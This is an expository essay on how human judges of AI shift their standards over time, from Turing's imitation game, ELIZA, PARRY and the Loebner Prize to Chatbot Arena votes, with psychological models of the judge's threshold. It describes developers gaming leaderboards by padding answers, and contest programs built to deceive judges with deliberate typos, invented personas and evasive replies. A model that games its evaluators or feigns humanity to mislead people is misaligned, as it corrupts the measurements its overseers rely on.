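# How human judges of AI change their standards, from Turing-test contests to preference leaderboards

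## What a human verdict on AI measures, and how it can shift

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence means having people judge an AI system's output and turning their verdicts into a score. Its best-known form is the Turing test, in which a person converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. In other forms, people rate a synthetic voice or a translation, or say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Buyers use such scores to choose models, and developers use similar judgments to train new ones.

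Human judges of AI include interrogators in a Turing test, raters in a rating study and voters on a public leaderboard. A score depends on the judges as well as on the machine. This matters most when someone compares scores from different dates, because an unchanged system can score worse a year later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, they found that the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3% between 2023 and 2024 on fourteen pairs of unchanged models.

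### Three formats and two kinds of verdict

Most human evaluations of AI use one of three formats. In human-or-machine identification, the judge talks to a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of games in which judges take the machine for a human. In a rating study, the judge reads or hears one output and rates it on a scale, say 4 out of 5, and the researchers average the ratings. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Leaderboards turn many such choices into a ranking, usually with a Bradley–Terry rating, a strength score that predicts how often one model beats another.

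Verdicts can also be absolute or relative. An absolute verdict compares one output, or a pair as a whole, with a standard the judge has in mind, such as "4 out of 5" or "both are bad". A relative verdict compares two outputs with each other. Ratings are absolute and choices between answers are relative, but identification can be either. If a judge talks to a single partner and declares it human, the verdict is absolute, because the judge relies on some idea of how people write. If the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and must say which is the person, the verdict is relative, and the machine passes when the judge picks it over the real human.

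Some evaluations collect both relative and absolute verdicts. Chatbot Arena gave voters four options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The first two are relative verdicts, while "both are bad" is an absolute one.

### A threshold model of one verdict

Chen and colleagues describe such a vote with a simple model. The judge perceives answer A as having quality $q_a$ and answer B as having quality $q_b$. The judge also has an acceptance threshold $r$, the quality an answer must reach before the judge will accept it. If the larger of $q_a$ and $q_b$ is below $r$, the judge rejects both. Otherwise the better answer wins. (The model leaves ties aside.)

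Suppose that, over many prompts, the quality of the better answer in each pair follows a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. If judges reject answers below a threshold of 5.0, they reject the better answer about 16% of the time. If they raise the threshold to 5.3, they reject it about 24% of the time, even though the answers and their ranking within each pair haven't changed. The increase is this large because many answers were just above the old threshold. For a much stronger pair, with a mean of 8, the same shift would raise rejections only from about 0.1% to 0.3%. The same change in judges' standards can therefore affect the scores of different systems by very different amounts.

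A judge could also produce the same 24% with the threshold still at 5.0, by reading more closely, noticing flaws they used to miss, and so perceiving every answer as 0.3 points worse. Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for either change because it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether the judge raised the threshold or read more closely.

The claim that the order stays the same holds for each pair of answers, but a leaderboard reports how often one model beats another among the votes that produce a winner. Suppose judges reject 16 of 100 pairs, and the stronger model wins 56 of the other 84, or 67%. A higher threshold then removes eight more comparisons. If the stronger model had won four of those eight, its share rises to 68%; if it had won all eight, its share drops to 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold model alone does not determine the share. They expect it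 to be stable because of the psychology of comparison. They can test this expectation, because judges who had merely become careless, or worse at telling answers apart, would push the stronger model's share towards one half.

Psychologists who study yes-or-no decisions separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two things apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to analyse visual search experiments, and the distinction also applies to a Turing test in which the judge meets one partner at a time. Suppose judges accept 70% of real people and 40% of machines as human, then become warier without getting better at detection. If their criterion rises by 0.3 standard deviations, they accept 59% of the people and 29% of the machines.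 The machines' pass rate falls by 11 points, and an observer could find the reason only by checking the acceptance rate for real people, which falls by the same amount.

Ordinary features of a test can move the criterion. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, the share of targets people miss can rise from about 10% to 30–40% purely because targets have become rare. Caruso and colleagues report that most of this rise comes from a change in the criterion, not in sensitivity. Rarity makes participants more reluctant to report a target when experimenters tell them whether each answer was right, but more willing to report one in some classification tasks without feedback. These experiments didn't involve judging chatbots, but a Turing test also has some proportion of machines among the partners, and its organisers also decide whether to tell the judges afterwards who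 was who.

### What can move a score

When a score changes between two dates, the threshold is only one suspect. The candidates are:

- The system. A company can replace the model behind a product name. Chen and colleagues cite tests of ChatGPT in which the model that users got in June 2023 handled a number of tasks differently from the one they had got in March. Even a fixed version can run with new background instructions or a tighter limit on answer length.
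- The prompts. People who have learned what a system can do may bring it harder questions, and then it will fail more often at the same level of ability.
- The interface. Arena added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023. Before that day no voter could give that verdict, whatever they thought.
- Who judges. Early buyers of a product tend to like it more than later buyers do, so its average rating can sink although no individual has changed their mind.
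- The judge. The same person may raise their threshold, read more closely, or come to trust different cues.

A cue is a feature of an output, such as a typo or great length, that judges take as a sign of humanity or quality. Changes in how judges interpret cues can alter relative verdicts as well as absolute ones. For example, a judge who takes length for thoroughness may prefer the longer of two answers. A year later, after seeing a lot of padding, the same judge may prefer the shorter one, even though neither answer has changed. In the threshold model, this is a change in $q_a$ and $q_b$ themselves, and asking for a choice instead of a rating does not prevent it.

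Scores can also change in meaning because of how they are calculated, even if every judge keeps the same habits. Elo-style systems raise or lower a model's rating after each contest according to the result and the opponent's strength, so the meaning of a rating shifts as new models join the pool. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, warns that two models with the same rating of 1200 may differ in strength if they earned it half a year apart.

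Judge drift is a change over time in people's verdicts on the same system and the same kind of task, caused by a change in the judges. The judges may be different people or the same people with new standards, and researchers have to follow individuals to tell which.

A developer games an evaluation by exploiting the way it produces scores, without making the improvement that the scores should reflect. If voters favour long answers, for example, the developer can train a model to write longer ones. The verdicts then change because the model has changed, though not in the respect that anyone wanted to measure, and not because the judges' standards have drifted. This is one reason researchers value frozen models, whose versions do not change. A frozen model cannot adapt to what judges reward, so retraining cannot explain a later change in the verdicts on it.

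A test may also have failed to measure the intended quality from the start. Judges who respond to fluency and overlook factual errors will produce a fluency score, and they may do so consistently for ten years. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist whose work in the 1920s underlies much of the later method of paired comparison, wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his method are not proportions of correct judgments but "merely proportions of similar judgments". If two thirds of voters prefer model A, that shows only how far they agree. Identification tests do have a correct answer, because the partner is either a person or a machine, but that answer establishes only whether the judge guessed right. A machine's ability to pass for human may still be a poor measure of its intelligence.

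One of these problems can also reduce another. Suppose developers have been winning votes by padding their models' answers, and judges then learn to stop rewarding it. The long-winded models lose ground because of judge drift, and the leaderboard becomes a better guide to quality. Drift makes scores from different dates hard to compare, but it doesn't necessarily make the later scores wrong.

### Why absolute verdicts should drift more than relative ones

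Psychologists had reasons to expect unstable absolute verdicts long before people began rating chatbots. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory holds that people judge a stimulus against a reference level that combines their past experiences, giving more weight to recent ones. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* (Tripp and Brown, 2016) gives a simple form of the theory, $J = k(S - \bar{S})$, where $J$ is the judgment, $S$ is the stimulus, $\bar{S}$ is the average of the stimuli the person has met, and $k$ fits the result to the response scale. When that average rises, people judge the same stimulus lower.

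A weight-judging experiment, used as a worked example in the software paper *bayes4psy*, shows this effect. Participants judged unseen objects placed on their palm, using nine labels from "very very light" to "very very heavy". One group began with ten rounds of light objects (45 to 85 grams) and the other with ten rounds of heavy ones (145 to 185 grams). Both groups then switched, unannounced, to the same medium set (95 to 135 grams). The estimated starting rating for the medium set was between 7.7 and 8.4 after light objects and between 5.2 and 6.4 after heavy ones. The gap shrank over the medium trials, so the influence of the earlier weights faded as people gained new experience.

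Yes-or-no verdicts shift in the same way. Siedenburg, Barg and Schepker (2021), in *Adaptive auditory brightness perception*, asked 20 listeners whether short excerpts of popular music sounded "rather bright" or "rather dull". Listeners called excerpts with the same neutral filtering "rather bright" 66% of the time in a session where the other excerpts were mostly duller, and 31% of the time in a session where they were mostly brighter. Judgments in the two sessions diverged after only six to ten trials. Siedenburg and colleagues closely reproduced the pattern with a decision criterion that follows recent sounds, which is much like letting $r$ follow recent answers in the threshold model.

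Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory replaces Helson's single reference level with the whole set of things a person has in mind. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgment as

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

where $R$ is the position of the item between the worst and best in the set, $F$ is the share of the set that ranks below it, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. To apply this to AI, take an answer of quality 6 when the answers a judge remembers run from 2 to 8 and 70% of them are worse. With $w$ at one half, $J$ is 0.68, or about 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Better systems arrive, the best remembered answer is now a 10, and only 40% are worse than a 6. The same answer gets 0.45, or about 3.7.

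Parducci tested the theory with small winnings. Participants turned over cards and rated their satisfaction with each payoff. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but one received mostly amounts near the top of its range and the other mostly amounts near the bottom. Mean satisfaction was 4.5 out of 7 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The theory predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent top payoffs with 30 cents would lower its mean satisfaction to 4.0, because every smaller payoff would look poor beside the new maximum. Parducci does not report testing this prediction. By the same logic, one outstanding new model could make people less satisfied with all the others by stretching the range, even if most of the answers they see are no different.

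The choice between the two theories remains open. Tripp and Brown repeated the card experiment with 40 students and fitted models to the data from 37 of them. Range-frequency theory described 21 of them better, and a single reference level described the other 16 better. The difference matters little for judges of AI, since both theories imply harsher ratings of an unchanged system as the systems around it improve. A larger doubt is whether results from short sessions with weights, sounds and cents extend to judgments of essays and computer code over a year. The results make drift plausible but don't show how large it should be. Drift can also make ratings more generous. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback rose sharply with no matching rise in quality.

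For relative verdicts the classic account is that of Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. The same specimen of handwriting strikes the same judge as better on some occasions and worse on others, so Thurstone gives each specimen a typical value $S$ and a spread $\sigma$ around it. The distance between two specimens is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

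where $x_{12}$ is the normal-curve value for the proportion of judgments that favour specimen 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's momentary deviations on the two. In the simplest case, with equal spreads and no correlation, this becomes 1.414 times $x_{12}$ in units of the spread. If two thirds of judgments favour specimen 1, then $x_{12}$ is 0.43 and the specimens lie about 0.6 units apart.

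Thurstone considers a judge in a generous mood, to whom specimens A and B both look a little better than usual. Comparing them cancels whatever the mood adds to both, and it would also cancel a stricter standard that lowered both equally. But comparisons give only the distances between specimens. Thurstone notes that the origin of the scale is arbitrary, so a ranking based on choices alone cannot show whether even the top answer is any good, which requires an absolute verdict.

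The cancellation is not always complete. An unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which exaggerates the difference between them, although Thurstone thought this effect slight for complicated things like handwriting. The order of presentation causes more trouble. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* describes a model by Michels and Helson in which people who meet two stimuli in succession compare the second with a blend of the first and their adaptation level. Suppose two answers both have quality 6, and the blend is 80% first answer and 20% adaptation level. If the adaptation level is 5, the blend is 5.8 and the second answer seems slightly better, but if the level rises to 7, the blend is 6.2 and the first seems better. Showing both answers on screen lets the judge look back at the first, which ought to weaken the effect, and randomising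 the order can spread what remains across both models.

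## Turing's judges and the first chatbots, 1948–1972

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report that appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that whether we consider something intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan behind it, we have little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has worked out the rules it follows.

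Those two people could also be the same person at different times. Someone who is impressed by a machine in January and has worked out its rules by June will judge it more harshly, although the machine hasn't changed. That would be judge drift, but with a different cause from the ones Helson and Parducci described. In their theories a judge becomes stricter after meeting better things, whereas in Turing's remark the judge only has to understand the machine.

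Turing followed the remark with an experiment. It involves two rather poor chess players, A and C, and a third person, B, who works a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing moves that a person carries out by hand. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the rules, without knowing which. Turing thought C might find it quite hard to tell, and mentioned having tried a less tidy version, but gave no results. A strong player might recognise the machine's style of play within a few moves, so fooling C would be little evidence of how the machine would fare with better judges.

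### The imitation game and the 70% forecast

Chess gave way to conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where Turing introduced the imitation game. It starts without a machine. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and an interrogator has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. (Later in the paper the machine's rival is a man, and most scholars take the machine's task to be passing for a human, not for a woman.)

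The criterion compares two error rates, which partly protects it against changes in the judges. If interrogators pick the wrong person in 30% of the games between a man and a woman, a machine has to fool them in 30% of its own games. If sharper interrogators err in only 20% of the games between a man and a woman, the machine's target also falls to 20%. The protection fails if the judges' new skill applies to only one kind of game. People who have learned how computers tend to answer will catch more machines, but they'll be no better at catching men who pretend to be women.

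Turing also made a forecast, which contains the best-known number in the paper. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, are among those who point out that this forecast about machines around the year 2000 is separate from the criterion. A machine that fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes would make the forecast true, but whether it meets the criterion depends on how often the man fools them. Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing*, notes that some commentators have reversed the forecast, reporting that Turing expected computers to deceive interrogators 70% of the time.

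Turing's forecast depends on people as well as on engineering. The average interrogator of 2000 would have lived with computers for years, and Turing did not explicitly allow for what that person might have learned to notice.

Turing did predict in the paper that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected people to become more lenient in this respect, whereas his 1948 remark gives a reason for them to become stricter. Both could happen with the same people, who might casually say that a computer is "thinking" but deny that it thinks after learning how the program works.

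Turing didn't want popular usage to settle whether machines can think, and "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" opens by dismissing as absurd a Gallup poll on the question. In the imitation game, people still give verdicts, but on a narrower question that has a correct answer.

### A jury that should not be expert about machines

Turing discussed the test again on BBC radio in January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. About 100,000 people listened, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Some told the BBC that thinking was a God-given prerogative of man, a standard no machine could meet however well it performed.

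In Turing's radio version of the 1950 test, a jury questions one hidden partner at a time, and a machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, who "should not be expert about machines". The jurors therefore judge each partner on its own, whereas the 1950 interrogator compares two.

Turing saw that jurors who met only machines could say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking, so he proposed that each juror judge many times and sometimes get a real person. A juror who always said "machine" would then make mistakes, but could still do it. Copeland considers the 1950 version better because jurors who are determined not to be fooled will call real people machines. In the 1950 version, the interrogator compares a person and a machine and must name one as the human, so suspicion alone can't decide the verdict.

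The machine could use "all sorts of tricks", such as waiting before it answered or making spelling mistakes. A spelling mistake helps the machine pass as human if jurors believe that machines spell perfectly, even though it is no sign of intelligence. Once jurors learn that machines make mistakes on purpose, it should stop helping. Later contest entrants extended the idea from single tricks to whole invented personalities.

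Copeland uses Turing's rule against experts on the jury to answer objections in which a specialist unmasks the machine with a clever test. The cognitive scientist Robert French, for example, proposed a test based on the fact that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". An interrogator could measure these reaction times in a sample of people beforehand, then see which contestant's times matched. Copeland replies that Turing allowed jurors to ask questions but not to use laboratory equipment, and that the reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds.

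The reply protects the test, but a pass then shows only that the machine can fool people who don't know where to look. The rule also doesn't keep the jury's standard constant, because a non-expert juror today may have exchanged typed messages with computers for years, which hardly any juror had done in 1952.

Turing gave another reason to expect trouble from knowledgeable judges. Once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, he said, they no longer regard the process as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". On that view, one might be tempted to define thinking as whatever mental processes we don't yet understand. Newman had noticed the same disappointment in people who learned that the big computers only add, multiply and use the results to choose the next sum. He compared them to visitors who look at the mosaics of Ravenna through binoculars and conclude that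 they aren't pictures, just little coloured stones with cement in between.

Newman also asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered at least 100 years. His 1950 forecast of fifty years was for a different achievement, which required only that judges make the wrong identification three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. Copeland reads the later forecast as one of full success, in which the machine does as well as the man in the original game.

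### Is the judge's response part of intelligence?

Turing titled the 1948 passage "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and scholars disagree about what the title means. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes it as a claim about the nature of intelligence. Her *Rethinking Turing’s Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020) explains the claim by analogy with colour. On one common view, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, because certain people's responses help determine what falls under them.

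On Proudfoot's reading, the imitation game provides the normal conditions for judging intelligence, and the average interrogator is the normal person. Her *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) says, roughly, that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an actual imitation game with no limits on the topic. Meeting this criterion is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail by being too unlike a person. The word "actual" excludes an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table of all possible conversations, because it would be far too large to build.

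She argues mainly that this reading explains the odd design of the game, in which Turing hid the machine, required it to deceive, gave it a human rival and counted the interrogator's mistakes. Turing is usually interpreted as a behaviourist, for whom intelligence is a matter of how a machine behaves, but a behaviourist could simply have set the machine some tasks and marked its answers.

Another scholar, Bernardo Gonçalves, objects that such a subjective standard would not help engineers build an intelligent machine and would reward programs designed merely to deceive. Proudfoot answers that a test can show engineers when they have succeeded without showing them how to do it. She adds that hiding the contestants, using average judges and questioning a human alongside the machine all help to remove personal bias. She also denies that the standard makes intelligence whatever society says it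 is, and Turing's scorn for the Gallup poll supports her.

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing held some response-dependent view of intelligence but raises a more damaging objection. Wheeler considers an AI expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent because they understand its program. Turing surely thought that such an expert could be mistaken. But if being intelligent is only a matter of appearing so to the average interrogator, the expert is wrong merely for disagreeing with a novice. Wheeler finds this hard to accept, and also suspects that the account is circular, because it explains intelligence through judgments that themselves require intelligence.

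Wheeler's alternative compares intelligence to water. People first identified water by its look, feel and taste, but its chemical structure is what makes it water, and a liquid that looks the same but has a different structure isn't water. Similarly, we would provisionally count a machine as intelligent based on the interrogator's verdict, presuming that it has the right kind of computation inside. We could withdraw the verdict if we later found that it didn't.

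The two readings treat changes in judges' standards differently. If an unchanged program fools average interrogators in one decade and nobody in the next, Proudfoot's criterion implies either that the program has stopped being intelligent or that we need to say which decade's interrogators count. On Wheeler's reading, the program is as intelligent as before and only the evidence has changed. Wheeler's reading seems more natural, but it leaves open which kind of computation would qualify, so an evaluator can't yet apply it. It also fits poorly with the 1952 discussion, in which Newman said that the rules forbid anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method" and Turing didn't object.

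### ELIZA and the therapist's role

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a program that ordinary people could talk to. ELIZA was a general conversation system, and the psychotherapist that most people associate with the name was one of the scripts it could run (*Eliza, Part 1*, a 2011 blog history). *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes a script as a set of keywords and phrases, each with its own decomposition rules, which break the user's sentence into parts, and reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts.

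The sample conversation in *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum's first paper on the program, shows what these rules can do. At one point the user types "You don't argue with me." The program handles the sentence in roughly these steps:

1. It finds a keyword, here "you", and swaps the pronouns, which gives "I don't argue with you".
2. A decomposition rule looks for "I", then any words, then "you", and keeps the words in between: "don't argue with".
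3. A reassembly rule puts "why do you think I" in front of those words and "you" after them.

The reply is "Why do you think I don't argue with you". The procedure requires no knowledge of what arguing is. If the user had typed "You don't swim with me", the same rules would have produced an equally smooth question about swimming.

When ELIZA finds no keyword, it either uses a stock remark with no content, such as a request to go on, or returns a reply it built from an earlier sentence. The second method produces the most impressive moment in the sample conversation. The user says that her father is afraid of everybody, then types the single word "Bullies". The program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA had found no keyword in "Bullies" and reused old material, and the user supplied the connection between the father, the bullies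 and the boyfriend that seems to come from a perceptive therapist.

The role of therapist makes such replies acceptable. Weizenbaum chose it because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. In the threshold model, the role lowers the user's acceptance threshold. A program posing as a travel agent would lose its customer with the same reply. So a single sentence of introduction can change a judge's standard, even if the program's ability and the judge's long-term habits stay the same.

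Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he found their reactions disturbing. In a story he told later, a secretary who had watched the work on the program for months began to talk to it, and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. The tendency to credit a program with understanding on such slight evidence is now called the ELIZA effect.

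The secretary knew at least that the machine was running a program, and still wanted privacy. This complicates Turing's 1948 remark that people who know a machine's rules lose the temptation to see intelligence in it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper opened with a similar idea, the saying that to explain is to explain away. One anecdote can't establish much, and wanting privacy isn't the same as believing that the program understands, but the story suggests that what people say about a machine when asked may differ from how they treat it.

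ELIZA's early conversations were not Turing tests, because users had no human conversation partner to compare it with and nobody counted how often they were wrong. Wellyanto and colleagues note that people nevertheless saw the program as a candidate for the test, and that Weizenbaum objected. Researchers properly scored ELIZA only decades later, when they used it as a baseline in tests of language models.

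### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY simulated a patient with paranoia. In 1972, Colby and colleagues formally tested whether psychiatrists could tell the program from real patients by asking them to judge interviews and transcripts from both.

Judges could excuse more odd replies from PARRY, which played a paranoid patient, than from ELIZA, which played a therapist. A therapist can answer every question with another question but has to seem attentive, whereas a paranoid patient can evade a question, take offence at it or abruptly return to a private grievance. A psychiatrist will tend to see these replies as symptoms, where another judge would see a broken program. PARRY's judges were experts in psychiatry rather than machines, so Turing's rule would have admitted them. Their expertise may even have helped the program, because they knew how strangely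 real patients can talk. Success with them would show that PARRY resembled a paranoid patient in a typed interview, but not that it could hold an ordinary conversation.

A later experiment with PARRY by Heiser, Colby and colleagues, published in 1980, shows how much the result depends on how one counts the verdicts. Copeland reports that judges made five mistakes in ten interviews, as many as one would expect from coin tosses, but only once did they mistake the computer for a human. In the other four cases, the judge took a human for the computer.

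Suppose that five of the ten interviews were with humans and five with the program. The judges then called their partner a computer in four of the five interviews with humans and four of the five with the program. They couldn't tell the two apart, yet the program's pass rate was only 20% because they suspected nearly everyone. In the terms used to analyze yes-or-no decisions, their sensitivity was zero and their criterion for accepting a partner as human was very strict. More trusting judges who were no better at telling the difference could have given the same program a pass rate of 80%. Ten interviews are far too few to estimate any of these rates reliably, but the same arithmetic would apply to a thousand.

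## Public Turing-test contests, 1991–2019

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges typed messages to hidden partners and tried to tell the programs from the people. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize each year for the program that seemed most human. The contest ran from 1991 until 2019 (*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, 2025), and nobody won the $100,000.

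Nearly three decades of verdicts don't clearly show whether judges became harder to fool, because the organisers kept changing the rules, the judges and the scoring, and the entrants studied what had fooled earlier judges.

### The first contest

The psychologist Robert Epstein, who directed the first contest, describes its planning in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). A committee that included Weizenbaum debated the design for nearly two years. It decided that ten judges would talk to ten hidden agents in turn, for about 15 minutes each. Six would be programs and four would be humans, known as confederates. The committee rejected Turing's 1950 arrangement of one machine and one person because the result would depend too much on which person each program faced.

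The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, then interviewed them. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee wanted people with "no special expertise in computer science". That criterion was close to Turing's 1952 rule for the jury.

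Each judge ranked all the agents from least to most human-like, then drew a line through the ranking to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans. The ranking was relative, but the line was closer to an absolute verdict because the judge had to decide how human an agent must seem to count as human. Only the ranking affected the annual prize, which went to the program with the best median rank. Under Epstein's plan, a program would pass the test if its median rank equalled or beat that of any human confederate, so one unconvincing human could make passing much easier.

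The committee expected the programs to fail badly in open conversation, so it gave each terminal a single topic and required the judges to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The referees tried to interpret this rule by imagining a conversation with a stranger on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. It was harder to decide whether a judge could ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo.

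The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Faulty equipment cut the number of confederates from four to two, leaving eight agents, and press deadlines cut each conversation to about seven minutes. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Two judges did the same for an entry by Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, and one did for a program that imitated a seven-year-old.

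Judges mistook a program for a human in eight of 60 cases (13%) and a human for a program in three of 20 (15%). In all three of the latter cases, the human was Cynthia Clay, a confederate whose topic was Shakespeare.

Some of the errors may have come from the instructions. The organisers had told the judges that at least two agents were human, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who took Clay for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human. Epstein replied that this could explain only two cases, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for human had ranked it above one or both confederates. When all the judges' rankings were combined, though, both humans placed above all six programs, including Weintraub's, which half the judges had called human.

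### Why whimsy passed and Shakespeare didn't

Weintraub's program had whimsical conversation as its topic, which is really a style, and it mostly talked nonsense. When one judge observed that a poet's whimsy differs from other people's, the program repeated the judge's whole sentence with "How do you know" in front. A program that did this while discussing Burgundy wines would have failed at its topic, but nonsense fit whimsical conversation, and a judge could take any apt reply the program happened to produce as a sign of a real person. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's simulated paranoid patient.

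The ban on trickery made the program hard to expose. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it, or asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both. In terms of the threshold model, the topic had lowered the judges' acceptance threshold, and the rules had made the judges worse at telling programs from people by barring the most informative questions.

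By contrast, at least one judge classified Clay, a human, as a computer on the grounds that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. The committee had kept specialist subjects away from the programs because it thought an expert system (a program with detailed knowledge of one field) would be too easy to recognise, but nobody prevented the human participants from showing the same kind of knowledge. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), the programmer Jason Hutchens, who later entered the contest, suggests that people with little experience of computers still expected about as much of them as people had in the 1960s. If so, Clay lost votes because judges imagined computers to be far more capable than any of the six programs in the contest.

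The judges had also tried ELIZA during their interviews, and more than one said afterwards that this had raised their expectations and that the contest programs had disappointed them. Adaptation-level theory would predict this if ELIZA had set their reference level. But this evidence is anecdotal, and half of the judges still accepted Weintraub's program as human.

### Tricks and the expectations they exploited

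Hutchens set out to win the 1996 contest with a program written in a single month. If he could beat people who had worked on their programs for years, he argued, something was wrong with the contest. He started by reading the transcripts of every earlier Loebner Prize. His program, HeX, then looked for a reply in roughly this order:

1. It searched the judge's sentence for keywords and used a stored answer if it had one that it hadn't used yet.
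2. It checked for common trick questions, such as sums or nonsense words, and answered with a prepared joke.
3. It tried a random text generator, which chose each word according to the words before it, and kept the result if it contained at least two of the judge's keywords.
4. It put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates, producing an evasive reply.
5. If all this failed, it complained about the judge's grammar or something similar.

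HeX won the contest. Hutchens had found from the transcripts that word-for-word repetition was the surest sign of a program, so he made sure HeX never did this. He had also noticed that long replies seemed more human than curt ones, so he wrote the templates to produce long replies.

Changing the subject worked because judges expected a machine to get stuck and a person to stray from the topic. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994 and came second in 1995, observed that judges disliked "I don't know" from a program but tolerated a reply that had nothing to do with the question. They were less willing to take up new topics the program offered. Whalen refused to use irrelevant replies and blamed this for losing to Weintraub.

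Some programs answered with a question, which exploited the belief that a machine only responds. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor who both judged and organised contests, says in Discover's *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* that the best programs seem to direct the conversation while the interrogator goes along. When a judge greeted the program Eugene Goostman with "how's tricks?", it said it hadn't understood, then asked about the judge's profession. This tactic also helps a program because judges don't question it while they are busy answering.

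Judges also tended to see humour as a sign that they were talking to a human. Elbot, the winner in 2008, made jokes about being a robot. When asked whether it thought it was funny, it described a nightmare in which none of the robots laughed. A judge might reason that a program would never draw attention to being one. But people made the same jokes. At the 2001 contest, a human participant replied "I need oil" when a judge said the participant was making mistakes and asked whether it felt all right (International Herald Tribune, 2001).

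Programmers also used typing to make their programs seem human. Entrants added the pauses and spelling mistakes that Turing had suggested in 1952, as well as visible corrections. The 1991 committee argued for months about whether to allow this. Weizenbaum and others thought it trivial and irrelevant, but the committee left the choice to the programmers. According to UBC News, the makers of Julie, a program with the personality of a teenage girl, varied its typing speed in 1997 to suggest a struggling typist. Another entrant made a program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions in the session. The slow typing limited the judge's evidence as well as suggesting a human typist.

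A prewritten personal history works because people expect a human to have a past and a consistent point of view. It also lets the programmer choose what the character can't be expected to know. Whalen invented a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. Whalen also put the cleaner in trouble over a stolen radio, hoping judges would ask about the theft. Judges who did got sensible answers, but other questions tended to get "Huh?" or "Beats me".

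Michael Mauldin developed such a history for his program Julia through trial and error. Julia spent most of its time as a helpful robot in online text-based worlds. When a judge in the 1991 contest asked its age, it answered truthfully that it was one year and ten months old. Mauldin then added a "contest mode", in which Julia claimed to be 21. The computer scientist Leonard Foner describes this in *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, along with several cases of people who met Julia outside a contest. One man flirted with it for 13 days and kept asking how it typed so fast. A woman Foner interviewed at first took it for a person with poor social skills who was obsessed with hockey, and wondered whether it had a disability. She realised it was a program when it began repeating its questions. With no reason to suspect a machine, she had looked for human explanations,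 as the psychiatrists did with PARRY. Contest judges should have been harder to fool because they had been told to expect machines.

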